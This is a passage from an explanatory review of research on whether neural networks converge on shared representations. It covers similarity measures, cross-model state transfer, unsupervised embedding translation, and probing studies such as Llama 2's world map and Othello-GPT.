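Ten neighbours out of 1,024 items is about 1% of the collection, which isn't very local. If the collection has only three lighthouses, eight of a lighthouse's ten neighbours must be other things, such as piers and church towers, and two networks may agree on those only because the collection has nothing closer. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) looked for the neighbours of the same 1,024 items in much larger collections, first a million captioned Wikipedia pictures and then 15 million from the wider web.

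The overlap between DINOv2's ten nearest neighbours and a language model's fell from 0.135 in the original collection to 0.008 in the largest. In a big enough collection, the image network can match a photograph of a car with cars in the same pose, while the language model matches its caption with captions about the same make of car. Most of the neighbours they still shared were near-duplicates, such as slightly different crops of one picture. An overlap of 0.008 is far above chance, which here is less than one in a million. But the two networks don't agree at every level of detail, as networks with the same representation would.

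Pairs of image networks and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections, even though any two networks might do worse at picking the same ten items from 15 million. When Koepke and colleagues instead compared the nearest 1% of each collection, the overlap between pictures and captions stayed about the same as the collection grew. Better language models were more similar to DINOv2 when the test used the nearest 1% of a million items, but not when it used the nearest ten. Agreement therefore seems to grow with capability only at the level of broad groupings. Koepke and colleagues think that even the "local" similarity that survived Gröger and colleagues' calibration is of this coarse kind.

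Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, object that a fixed number of neighbours covers shorter distances in a larger collection, so at least part of the fall in overlap comes from the change of scale. Koepke and colleagues make a similar point when they call the test finer-grained, so the two groups disagree less than they seem to. The speed of the fall is more informative. When Shi and colleagues enlarged a collection from 256 pictures to 16,384, the typical overlap between image networks and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. Pairs of image networks lost a little over half of their overlap, and copies of one language model trained from different random starting points lost hardly any.

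Koepke and colleagues also checked whether the 2024 trend had continued by testing 55 language models, including recent ones, on the original 1,024 items. Recent models scored higher than older ones on tests of science, general knowledge, logic and arithmetic, but their similarity to DINOv2 did not rise at the rate the earlier trend implied and seemed to level off. The trend partly continued for measures closer to plain text prediction. The image network could have limited the similarity, although the levelling off appeared with all four sizes of DINOv2.

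Koepke and colleagues had one of Google's Gemini models describe photographs in up to 500 words, far more than a Wikipedia caption. Longer captions increased the similarity between image networks and language models only up to somewhere between 100 and 250 words, where it levelled off well below the similarity between two image networks. They infer that most of the remaining gap comes from differences in how the networks organise information, not from information missing from the captions. Even 500 words leave out much of what a photograph contains, but if missing detail were the main obstacle, the second 250 words should have helped at least a little.

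The apparent size of the gap depends on the measure. The similarity between image networks and language models was 83–92% of that between two image networks when measured with CKA, which is dominated by a few broad patterns. It was only 51–58% with a measure that ranks all the distances between items. When Koepke and colleagues compared only photographs from the same category, the result from the second measure rose to 77–85%. This increase is hard to reconcile with their statement that the gap is largest for the finest detail.

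Each picture in the Wikipedia data had one caption, but a caption could fit many pictures. Koepke and colleagues also ran a test with a dozen generated images for every caption. The closest neighbours of an image were then often others made from the same caption, while the closest neighbour of the caption was a caption for something else. Neighbour overlap fell although neither network had changed, which they count as a limitation of the measure.

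They prefer the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's idea of the *Umwelt* to Plato's cave. An Umwelt is the world as a particular animal perceives it, such as a tick's world of warmth or a bat's world of echoes. They think image networks and language models have different Umwelten that partly overlap.

### Neighbours and distances

Neighbour overlap differs from CKA in considering only nearby items and in ignoring exact distances. You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, argue that Gröger and colleagues' results could reflect either difference. To find out which, they used minimum spanning trees to build a measure that covers the whole collection but ignores exact distances. Each tree connects all 1,024 items, directly or through other items, using 1,023 links with the smallest possible total length. The score is the share of links that two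 networks' trees have in common.

After calibration, this score rose with capability just as neighbour overlap did, over the same 204 pairs. You and colleagues conclude that convergence extends to the global structure. They then made shared links count for less when the two networks disagreed about the distance:

weight = e^(−|ln(d₁/d₂)| / t)

Here d₁ and d₂ are the distances in the two networks, measured on a common scale, and a smaller t makes the test stricter. A link whose distances differ by 10% counts as 0.91 when t is 1, 0.39 when t is 0.1, and less than 0.0001 when t is 0.01. At those three settings, the average score fell to about 83%, 35% and 5.5% of its original value for the trees, and to about 86%, 39% and 5.8% for neighbour overlap.

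The dramatic last figures come from a setting where even a 1% mismatch removes almost two-thirds of a link's weight. The shrinking advantage of larger networks as the test became stricter is more informative. As networks get larger, they seem to become more similar in which items they group together, but much less so in how far apart they place them.

Shi and colleagues show that the trees capture less global structure than they appear to. A minimum spanning tree always contains the link between each item and its nearest neighbour. In their own comparison of image networks with language models, these links made up about 88% of those that two trees shared. The tree score therefore mostly measures neighbour overlap, with one neighbour instead of ten, which would explain why the two measures in You and colleagues' study were correlated at 0.97. The other links matched more often than chance,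 but Shi and colleagues could not establish that larger networks shared more of them.

The existing networks that Shi and colleagues tested differ in which distances are longer, not only in how they stretch them. The researchers looked for the best possible stretch to match the networks' distances. Beyond a simple rescaling and shift, it accounted for only about 0.1% of the mismatch.

Huh and colleagues' derivation assumed that the picture learner and the word learner have the same training objective. Shi and colleagues proved that in a similar idealised world, two learners with different contrastive objectives would put all distances in the same order but still differ in the distances themselves, however much data they had. When they trained real image networks with those two objectives, even the neighbours did not reliably match across networks.

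### Whether calibration hides global convergence

The most important criticism in *From Plato to Aristotle* is of the calibration. The chance level of CKA depends on effective dimension, which is roughly how many independent directions a layer's vectors spread over. For two layers with effective dimensions p and q, shuffled pairs of n items have an average CKA of

√(pq) / (n − 1)

The chance level varies from layer to layer. After each shuffle, Gröger and colleagues take the best score across layers, which tends to come from the layers with the largest effective dimension. The best score for the real pairs may come from other layers, so they may be subtracting the chance level of one set of layers from the score of another.

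Calibration can reverse a trend. Suppose a small language model has a best score of 0.60 and a threshold of 0.40, and a larger one has a best score of 0.70 and a threshold of 0.60. The observed score rises with size, but the calibrated score falls from 0.33 to 0.25.

Shi and colleagues calibrated CKA for four families of language models. The numbers below are rank correlations between a model's size and its best CKA with an image network, averaged over image networks. A value of 1 means similarity always rises with size, and −1 means it always falls.

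| Family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The threshold grew at least as fast as the score in the first three families, but in Pythia the score grew faster. When Shi and colleagues used the middle or last layer instead of searching for the best one, the calibrated trend kept its direction in all four families. The drop that Gröger and colleagues found could therefore come from the search rather than the networks.

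Shi and colleagues leave open whether networks are converging globally, which seems right given how little data there is. They had only three sizes of LLaMA-1 and three of OpenLLaMA, and three models will line up in order of size by chance one time in six.

The trend in neighbour overlap, which was supposed to be the robust measure, also depends on how the vectors are prepared. Huh and colleagues clipped extreme values in the vectors before comparing them. With clipping, both neighbour overlap and CKA rose with model size in the middle layers of the BLOOMZ models, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.70. When Shi and colleagues scaled the vectors to the same length without clipping, the correlations became −0.92 and −1.00. These results cover only one model family at one depth.

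Some newer evidence favours a global match. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) compares how hidden states affect output instead of how networks encode inputs. For each word a language model can produce, one direction of change in the hidden state most increases the model's tendency to produce it. Image classifiers have similar directions for their categories. A single rotation, fitted on some of the words, approximately mapped one network's directions onto another's, including those for words and categories left out of the fitting. A rotation preserves all distances and angles, so a good fit means the whole layout matches. However, the fit is only approximate, and networks could share a layout for words and categories without sharing one for the pictures and sentences they process.

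### Similarity without learning

Networks can also resemble each other before training. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) gave 14 language models 800 questions on mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. The average CKA was 0.612 between trained models and 0.864 between untrained models with random parameters. Neighbour overlap with five neighbours was also higher for the untrained models, at 0.592 against 0.435. Usama and Chang conclude that much of the similarity between language models comes from their shared design, and that training makes them less similar.

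The CKA figures are hard to interpret because they have no shuffled baseline. The models' vectors also had more numbers than there were questions, and width inflates CKA most in that situation. Usama and Chang centred the vectors as a precaution, but this doesn't remove the effect of width. The neighbour figures are harder to dismiss, because chance would give less than 0.01. A likely explanation is that even an untrained network preserves some information about its input. If two questions share most of their words, their vectors will probably be similar whatever the parameters are.

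That explanation doesn't extend to pictures and captions, because nothing in an untrained language model connects the word "lighthouse" with what a lighthouse looks like. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) also compared untrained image networks with 162 trained ones, and found that the untrained networks shared some structure, but that it was very different from what the trained networks had learned. So the similarity between trained networks needn't be left over from their starting point, even when untrained networks score higher on similarity.

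Usama and Chang also found that the trained models were more alike on questions that most of them got wrong (CKA 0.897) than on those that most got right (0.830). One would expect the reverse if networks became alike by representing the world accurately. Mathematics did show the reverse, with 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones, perhaps because there are few correct ways to do arithmetic. Within the models, CKA fell from 0.875 to 0.274 after the layer at which a probe, a small model trained to read hidden states, could first predict whether the answer would be correct. The models seem to process a question similarly and then work towards an answer differently.

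### What perfect agreement would show

Even if future networks scored 1 on every measure of similarity, the strength of their agreement as evidence about the world would depend on how independent the networks were. Ten newspapers that print the same story count as only one source if they all took it from the same news agency.

*Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) acknowledges that networks of this size can't have fully independent training data. Language models learn from much the same web pages, and many image networks learn from pictures on the same web. The paper argues that a match between image networks and language models can't come only from shared data, since pictures and text have little direct overlap, but it treats separating the effects of shared data from those of shared structure in the world as an open question. The test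 items aren't independent either. Alexei Efros, who co-wrote *Back into Plato's Cave*, told Quanta Magazine that the Wikipedia pictures and captions contain very similar information by design.

Pictures and text also both come from people, as Ramidi and Scharp pointed out, and people may choose the same subjects for both. Shark attacks, for example, get far more pictures and articles than their frequency justifies. An image network and a language model could both learn to associate sharks with injured swimmers, and their representations could match perfectly while greatly exaggerating the danger. Training on more data of the same kind would only reinforce the error.

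Models could also agree because their designs are similar, since most of the networks in these comparisons are transformers. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often aim for systems that reason and perform as people do, and that a design may succeed partly because it suits the available computer chips. Networks selected in these ways might resemble each other even if very different ones could represent the world just as well.

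A perfect score would also cover only the items tested. Yao and colleagues point out that two networks can match on one set of inputs and differ on another, so they might agree about holiday photographs and disagree about X-rays. A perfect score wouldn't solve the disjunction problem either, since both networks could treat a horse at dusk as a dog.

Any structure that an image network and a language model share can't come from spelling or grammar, which pictures lack, or from how neighbouring pixels vary, which text lacks. A modest overlap between their representations of pictures and captions is therefore better evidence about the world than a much higher overlap between two language models.

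Low scores wouldn't show that either network's representation was inaccurate. A road map and a geological map of the same county can both be accurate, although one groups villages by the roads between them and the other by the rock beneath them. Similarly, the network that matched cars by pose and the one that matched them by make both represented the cars accurately.

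## Whether one model can use another's internal states

Two networks' outputs don't depend on the score that measures their similarity, and the differences the score overlooks may greatly affect those outputs. A more demanding test puts one network's hidden state into another and checks whether the second network then produces the right output.

One version of this test, stitching, goes back to 2015. Researchers cut two trained networks in half, join the front of one to the back of the other with a connecting layer, and measure how well the combined network performs. *Model Stitching* (2023) calls this a test of interchangeability and argues that an accuracy figure is easier to interpret than a geometric distance.

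The test is only strict if the connecting layer is simple. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) contrasts training this layer until the combined network performs well with fitting it so that the first network's states match the second's. Training for performance lets the layer perform part of the task itself. *Model Alignment Search* (2025) adds that a successful connection can ignore natural variation in the second network's states. For example, a layer that turned every picture of a dog into one typical "dog" state would pass an animal-naming test, even if the second network normally distinguishes sleeping dogs from running ones.

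### France in place of Germany

Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Plato's Key*, tested language models with a connection that involves no such training. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Run one model, the donor, on a text that mentions France, and record its hidden state at the word "France".
2. Rotate and scale that state.
3. Give a second model, the recipient, the prompt "The capital of Germany is", and put the converted state in place of its own state at "Germany".
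4. Let the recipient continue. It would normally answer "Berlin", so if it answers "Paris", the transfer has worked.

They chose the state at the country's name because earlier research suggests that a model recalls facts in two stages. The early and middle layers build a kind of key at the name, which later layers use to look up the answer in the model's parameters. The recipient therefore has to supply the capital of the country that the donor provides.

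The conversion is

ẑ = μ_B + sR(z − μ_A)

Here z is the donor's state, μ_A and μ_B are the two models' average states, R is a rotation (or reflection) and s is a single number that adjusts the overall spread. In two dimensions, suppose the donor's average is (1, 1) and its state for France is (4, 1), which is 3 to the right of the average. If R is a quarter-turn anticlockwise, s is 2 and the recipient's average is (5, 5), the converted state is 6 above that average, at (5, 11).

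Some rotation is nearly always necessary. Ramidi and Scharp point out that even two runs of the same training method start from different random numbers and end up with vectors that point in different directions. But a rotation can't correct a real difference in layout, such as France being closer to Spain in one model than in the other.

Even a rotation has many adjustable numbers, about 8.4 million between two models whose vectors have 4,096 entries. Cheng and colleagues calculated it directly from fewer than 5,000 facts and tested it on subjects they had not used in the calculation. They fitted it to the two models' states and not to the recipient's answers, which makes it much less likely that the rotation itself, rather than information in the other model's states, produces the correct answers. They did use the recipient's answers to choose which layers to connect, but on a separate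 set of facts.

### What the recipient does with the borrowed state

Cheng and colleagues tested 20 pairs drawn from 12 models in eight families, with 1.5 to 27 billion parameters each. The 8,800 facts covered 16 relations, such as countries and their capitals or books and their authors. For each pair of models, they used only facts that both could recall unaided.

The recipient gave the donor's answer in a median of 41% of swaps, with a range of 34% to 46% across the pairs. Control conversions, including random rotations, never exceeded 2.2%. When the recipient received its own state for "France" instead of the donor's, the median was 55%, so the donor's states worked about three-quarters as well as the recipient's own. Even the recipient's own states fell well short of 100%, probably because later words in the prompt had already picked up information about Germany from earlier layers.

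Whether the two models came from the same family made little difference. The median was 43% for the nine pairs within a family and 40% for the eleven pairs across families. The best result, 46%, came from moving states from GLM-4-9B to Llama-3.1-8B, which have different developers.

More flexible conversions rarely helped. A conversion that could also stretch some directions more than others was significantly better than the rotation in four pairs and significantly worse in three. A small trained network was better in one pair and worse in eleven. This suggests the models lay out these subjects in much the same way, which fits the evidence for a shared global layout better than the evidence against it. But a flexible conversion can also fail because it was trained on too few examples, and the recipient may still work when a state is only roughly in the right place.

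Much of the information the recipient model needs also fits into fewer dimensions. When Cheng and colleagues reduced each model's states to the 256 directions in which they varied most, the rotation had only about 33,000 adjustable numbers and kept a median of 74% of its accuracy. Converting a state through a third model kept 99% of the accuracy of converting it directly, so the rotations for different pairs of models are consistent with one another.

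Cheng and colleagues also tested facts that a recipient model stores but fails to recall, which they call dark memories. A donor's state recovered 18% of these. According to EconoTimes' *Stanford Team Uses Plato's Key to Transfer AI Signals* (2026), controls recovered 1.1% or less. Cheng and colleagues infer that a model can have a fact in its parameters but fail to recall it because it has built a poor key. This inference depends on the donor's state acting only as a key. If the donor's state for France already contained a trace of "Paris", the recipient could answer correctly without having stored the fact.

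### Matching states that have no effect

Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, found that a good match between two models' states does not guarantee that the recipient model can use the donor's. A small trained network converted the donor's states for whole questions into the recipient's. For three pairs of models, the converted state was closest to the right question out of 20 in 45–50% of cases, compared with 5% by chance. But replacing a state inside the recipient with the converted one significantly changed what the recipient wrote in only one pair. In that pair, the text resembled the donor's question in 23% of 30 trials, compared with none for an unrelated state.

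Even the successful transfers produced odd results. For example, the state for "What is the square of 9?" led the recipient model to write about the area of a triangle. Cárdenas Piepereit concludes that the experiment transferred a vehicle (a pattern that affects the output) but not its content.

Both failures had Mistral-7B as the recipient. Cheng and colleagues got 34% with the same model, their lowest score but far above the controls, so the failures may be due to the method. Cárdenas Piepereit averaged the states over a whole question and inserted the result at the end of the prompt "Answer:", where the model would not normally have a state like that. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) derives a limit on a stitched network's error from how similar the two networks' representations are. That limit applies to the best connection of a given kind, which researchers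 may not find.

Researchers have also transferred steering vectors between models. A steering vector is a direction added to a model's hidden states to push its behaviour one way, for example towards harmful content. In *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used a linear map to convert these vectors from one model to another. The map also worked for concepts that were not used to fit it, and vectors from small models could steer larger ones.

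*On the Opportunities and Challenges of Prefill-to-Autoregressive Cross-Model Transfer* (2026) passes many hidden states at once from a large Qwen model to a small one, which then does better on long mathematics problems than it does alone. This is more useful than changing "Berlin" to "Paris", but it is weaker evidence of a shared structure because both models come from one family and the connection between them is trained.

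### Translating without paired examples

Plato's Key needs thousands of pairs of states known to correspond. If two networks have the same layout, researchers should be able to match the layouts by shape alone, without those pairs.

In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a translator, vec2vec, between models that turn a passage of text into a single embedding. They used a million passages for each of the two models, with no passage in both sets. The translator had to meet three main conditions. Its translations had to be indistinguishable from the second model's real embeddings, translating there and back had to return the original, and translation had to preserve the similarities between embeddings. Dropping either of the last two conditions cut the accuracy for one pair of models from 91% to zero.

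Jha and colleagues tested each translation by checking whether the closest of 8,192 candidates was the embedding of the same passage. This was true in 82–100% of cases when the models were built on different underlying networks. Some of their other results are less impressive, because three of the models shared an underlying network and their embeddings matched almost perfectly without translation. A program that reconstructs text from embeddings also recovered some information about up to 80% of a set of company emails from their translated embeddings.

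Both sets of passages came from the same collection of questions and Wikipedia answers. On medical records, accuracy for models with different underlying networks fell to between 1% and 60%. Accuracy with CLIP, which was trained on images as well as text, ranged from 0% to 72%. Jha and colleagues call their claim the Strong Platonic Representation Hypothesis, but it covers only networks with the same training objective and the same kind of data.

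Matching images to words is harder. In *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025) began with ten categories, such as cats, dogs and airplanes. They averaged an image network's vectors for each category, did the same for a language model's vectors, and looked for the pairing of image averages with word averages that best preserved the distances between categories. If cats are closer to dogs than to airplanes among the images, the same should hold among the words. Ten categories allow 3,628,800 pairings, few enough to check them all. With one combination of networks, the best pairing was correct for every category.

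To get that result, the researchers had to know which pictures belonged together. The 51.1% accuracy mentioned earlier comes from a harder test of the same two networks, in which a program grouped the pictures. With a different language model, the accuracy was 37.3%. The researchers also supplied the ten correct category names, so the only remaining task was to match the names to the groups.

Accuracy fell for larger sets of categories, although Schnaus and colleagues had picked sets on which the networks agreed unusually well. They doubt the method could work for abstract concepts that appear in only one kind of data. A poor match can also result from the search for the best pairing. On one set of ten categories, the best pairing was entirely correct, but a common shortcut for finding it got only 38% right.

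Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026) have since used a better search to go much further in *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*, matching individual pictures and captions without using known pairs. They first matched 30 broad clusters in each collection and then refined the result. For the average picture, about 15% of captions were closer to it than its own caption was, where chance would give 50%. The figure was 0.06% for CLIP, which was trained on 400 million captioned pictures, and close to chance for vec2vec. Matching worked best for networks whose layouts were already similar by measures such as CKA.

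The match was therefore only coarse, but a method from November 2026 is much more precise. *From Pairwise to Collective* (2026) pools several image networks given the same pictures and several text networks given the same texts, then looks for a single match between the two pools. Matching each pair of networks separately failed in 68 of 105 attempts, while pooling succeeded for every pair and reduced the average error from about 15% to 1%. Some of the apparent gap between images and text therefore came from weak matching methods. All these methods still depend on the two collections covering similar subjects, so they would find little to match between holiday photographs and tax law.

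Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, come closest to repeating Plato's Key across images and text. They used a single map, similar to a rotation, to connect image networks to a language model that they had fine-tuned on text alone, and the language model wrote captions for the pictures. The translation relied on paired examples, because they fitted the map on captioned pictures. But to write the captions, the language model had to use states that came from an image, and a similarity score doesn't measure that ability.

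### Whether the hypothesis has been "validated"

Two days after Cheng and colleagues published their results, the AI researcher Andrew Trask (2026) argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis has been Validated* that neural networks are "converging on the same neurons" and that companies are spending billions of dollars on near-copies of one AI. The post is more hedged than its title, since Trask introduces several conclusions with "if true". Earlier that month, Mineault (2026) had called the hypothesis highly influential but "somewhat controversial" in *Platonic Representations in visual cortex*.

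Cheng and colleagues replaced one of the recipient's hidden states, a temporary pattern of activity. They did not move any neurons or change any of the recipient's parameters. Their rotation also spreads each number in the donor's vector across many numbers in the recipient's. If the two models had the same neurons, reordering the numbers would have been enough.

Trask also suggests a company might find that 99.99% of the neurons it is paying to train already exist in its earlier models. Nobody has measured that figure. Plato's Key could not have done so, because its main test used only facts that both models already recalled, and so could not show how many facts one model recalls that another doesn't.

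According to Trask, the same neurons appear even when developers change the data or the training method, or train on images instead of text. But all twelve models in Plato's Key were language models, and they presumably learned about France from many of the same web pages. Balestriero and LeCun's results suggest that the training method matters a lot. They trained a small text network to give similar vectors to different descriptions of the same scene. On the 1,024 Wikipedia pictures that Huh and colleagues used, its neighbour overlap with DINOv2 was 0.184 out of a possible 1, compared with 0.154 for a language model 660 times larger.

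Trask goes on to argue that AI will stop improving:

1. Separately trained networks end up with the same concepts.
2. So training gathers concepts that already exist and does not create new ones.
3. The supply of concepts is limited, so AI capability will probably level off once networks have gathered them all.

Trask compares this to an oil rig, which can become more efficient but can't create more oil. Even if the first two steps were right, they would not show how much oil is left. Two students who learned chemistry from the same textbook will have much the same concepts, but that doesn't show that the book covers all of chemistry.

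Trask has better support for his claim that concepts are stable enough to move between networks, which could make it easier to find out what a network has learned. Plato's Key supports this claim for the subjects of simple facts. It provides much less evidence about whether the shared structure is a model of reality, because a swap counts as successful when the recipient gives the donor's answer, whatever that answer describes. Two models trained on Tolkien could presumably exchange their states for "Gondor" as easily as those for "France", and the recipient would name "Minas Tirith" as the capital.

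## Finding the world inside a single model

Plato's Key did not compare the models' states with the world. To make that comparison, researchers need known facts, such as the latitudes of cities, and a way to look for those facts inside the model, usually a probe.

A researcher who wants to probe for latitude runs thousands of place names through a language model and records the hidden state at the end of each name as a vector z. The probe's estimate is

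latitude ≈ w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b

A fitting procedure finds the weights w and the constant b that bring these estimates closest to the true latitudes, with a penalty for large weights. The researcher then tests the probe on places left out of the fitting. The language model doesn't change during this process.

The standard worry is that the probe learns the answers itself instead of reading them from the model. It is fitted to the true answers, and with thousands of weights it could memorise many of them. Testing on new places guards against simple memorising. Researchers also run the same kind of probe on a network with random parameters, since anything it finds there can't come from training. Hewitt and Liang proposed another control in 2019, which is to scramble the answers, so that Oslo might get the latitude of Lima. If the probe does nearly as well with scrambled answers as with real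 ones, its success is no evidence about the model.

### Colour words

*Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2021) examined whether models trained only on text arrange colour words as people see colours. The researchers took the 18 most common colour names from a survey in which 51 people named each of 330 colour samples. They gave each name a position in CIELAB, a three-dimensional space in which distances correspond to how different two colours look. They put the names into hundreds of matching sentences, such as "the skirt is red", and recorded the hidden states of BERT and two similar models.

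Their first test, which used no probe, checked whether ranking the 153 pairs of names by similarity gave the same order in the model as in CIELAB. For BERT's best layer the rank correlation was 0.24, so about 62% of comparisons between pairs agreed, compared with 50% by chance. The match came mainly from broad groups. In both, violet was close to purple, lavender and pink, and far from olive and black, but the order within such groups didn't match consistently.

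The second test fitted a linear map from the model's vectors to CIELAB. The map explained far more of the variation with the real colours than with scrambled ones, a difference of 0.76 for BERT. This is weaker evidence than the first test's lower correlation, because people's naming choices also carried information about the colours. The map's input for each colour sample was an average of the vectors for the names people had given that sample. Even random vectors for the 18 names would have shown which names people chose, and so roughly what colour the sample was. Scrambling the colours also breaks the link between names and colours, so the control can't separate this effect from the model's contribution.

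Much simpler methods of representing text did almost as well on the first test. FastText, which gives each word one fixed vector, had a correlation of 0.23, and plain PMI counts reached 0.17. Huh and colleagues later got roughly the same layout of colours using only how often colours appeared together in photographs. Text and pictures both carry this structure, as their derivation would predict. But CIELAB describes human vision more than light. Violet and red light lie at opposite ends of the spectrum, yet people see violet as close to pink.

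### A map in Llama 2

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) tested whether Llama 2 models represent facts that don't depend on human vision. They fitted linear probes to the models' activations to predict the latitude and longitude of places and the dates of people, works and news stories. The scores below are R² on names that weren't used to fit the probes. A probe that predicted the average position for every place would score about 0.

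| Names | Number | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | Llama 2, 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 39,585 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Historical figures (year of death) | 37,539 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Songs, films and books (release date) | 31,321 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| News headlines (publication date) | 28,389 | 0.56 | 0.75 |

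Nonlinear probes hardly improved on these scores. Asking the model for a place's coordinates before giving the name also made little difference, so the model seems to work out roughly where a place is whether or not it is prompted to.

Gurnee and Tegmark point out that a probe could score well on a model with no map, because the probe itself could learn where countries are. Suppose the model records only which country a place is in, with an unrelated direction for each country. A probe trained to predict latitude could give the direction for France a weight of 47 and the one for Japan a weight of 36, and its prediction for each place would be near the middle latitude of that place's country.

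To test this, they left out all the places in one country and fitted the probe to the rest, repeating this for other countries. They scored each place by the share of all places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own predicted location was. For the largest model, this share averaged 7% normally and 16% when the place's country was left out. Random guessing would give 50%. The probe tended to put a missing country in the right direction but not the right position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model has a map, because labels for larger regions could produce the same result.

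### The company words keep

In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) reran part of this study with static word vectors instead of a language model. These vectors record which words each word tends to appear with, and they stay the same in every context. He represented "Caspian Sea" by averaging the vectors for "Caspian" and "Sea", and fitted the same kind of probe. The probe reached an R² of 0.50–0.59 for coordinates and 0.42–0.57 for year of death, while his own probes of the smallest Llama 2 reached 0.87 and 0.78.

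Louwerse and Zwaan had already recovered the relative positions of cities from word statistics in 2009, and Liétard and colleagues found in 2021 that three early language models predicted city coordinates no better than static word vectors did. Gurnee and Tegmark objected that such studies used small models and only a few hundred cities. That objection doesn't apply to a comparison on their own data.

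Averaging the words in a name also puts static vectors at a disadvantage, because it can't separate two places or people who share a name. Barenholtz therefore tried vectors with one entry per Wikipedia article, which still don't process context. On the places and people these cover, they scored 0.79 for both coordinates and 0.80 for year of death, against about 0.9 and 0.82 for Llama 2. The gap was larger in distance, with half of Llama 2's estimates within 758 km of the right place, compared with 2,448 km for the Wikipedia vectors. Llama 2 did better even though it had to identify each place from its name, while each Wikipedia vector was already tied to a specific place.

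R² can be high even for a crude map. A map that put every place at the average position of the places in its country would score 0.96 or 0.97. Barenholtz concludes that most of Llama 2's advantage over word vectors lies in assigning places to the right country and people to the right century, which richer word associations could also make possible.

His own results contain some evidence of a finer map. After he removed from Llama 2's hidden states everything he could linearly predict from a place's country, a new probe still put places within a country in roughly the right order, with correlations of 0.55 from north to south and 0.53 from east to west. When he also removed what the static vectors could predict, the correlations fell only to 0.46 and 0.39. Gurnee and Tegmark's results for American places, which Barenholtz didn't rerun, also suggest that the model encodes more than country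 labels, because it scored 0.80 on places all in one country. Labels for states could explain part of that score, but when Gurnee and Tegmark left out whole states, the average error on the measure they used for missing countries rose only from 14% to 19%.

When Barenholtz also left out whole continents, every kind of vector did worse than guessing the average position. This doesn't rule out a map, because longitude isn't a linear function of position on a globe. A linear probe fitted to the other continents could misplace the Americas badly even if the model had arranged all its places as a perfect globe. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) fits flexible functions of place and date, which allow for curved arrangements. It finds curved structures for both in the same Llama 2 model, using American places and works released since 1950.

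Superficial statistics and representations of the real world aren't really alternatives, although Gurnee and Tegmark framed the issue as a choice between them and Barenholtz tests it in those terms. In the static vectors, names of southern places lie close to "dengue", presumably because the mosquitoes that spread the disease need a warm climate. Huh and colleagues make the same point more generally in their derivation: things occur together in text partly because they occur together in the world. If the structure in word statistics comes from the world, the success of static vectors shows that text contains geography, not that the probe has found something other than geography.

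This reply doesn't refute Barenholtz's narrower point that a high probe score doesn't show that a model has built anything beyond word associations. Some of those associations are also misleading about the world. Names of eastern places lie close to British spellings such as "organising", so a probe that relied on spelling would probably put the Falkland Islands too far east. The structure needn't come from a real place, either. A 2012 study by Louwerse and Benesh, which Gurnee and Tegmark cite, found the layout of Middle-earth in the text of *The Lord of the Rings*.

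### Editing a board

Even a perfect probe result doesn't show that the model uses what the probe reads. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) tested this with the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. A game record lists only the squares played, so it doesn't give a disc's current colour, which may have changed several times.

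Li and colleagues trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million computer-generated games made of random legal moves. The training data contained only sequences of moves, with one token for each of the 60 playable squares, and no board or rules. On new games, the model's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorising whole games can't explain this. When they picked one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data, the error rate was still only 0.02%.

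A nonlinear probe read the state of each square (black, white or empty) with an error rate of 1.7%. The same kind of probe had an error rate of about 26% on a network with random parameters. Linear probes of the trained network never had an error rate below 20%.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) explains why the linear probes had failed. Othello-GPT encodes a disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. To identify a black disc, a probe would need the rule "black if it is mine and black is to move, or if it is yours and white is to move", which a linear probe can't express. A linear probe trained to classify squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty" was right 99.6% of the time. Researchers can therefore miss a structure if they look for it using categories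 the model doesn't use.

To find out whether the model used this structure, Li and colleagues edited it:

1. They gave Othello-GPT part of a game and read the board from its hidden states with the probe.
2. They adjusted the hidden states until the probe reported one square differently, such as a black disc where there had been a white one.
3. They let the model finish its prediction from the adjusted states.
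4. They compared its top moves with the legal moves on the edited board, counting both illegal moves it chose and legal ones it missed.

The edit reduced the model's errors in predicting legal moves on the altered board from an average of 2.68 to 0.12. It worked even for boards that no legal game could produce, where average errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Othello-GPT can't have memorized which moves follow such positions, because no game contains them.

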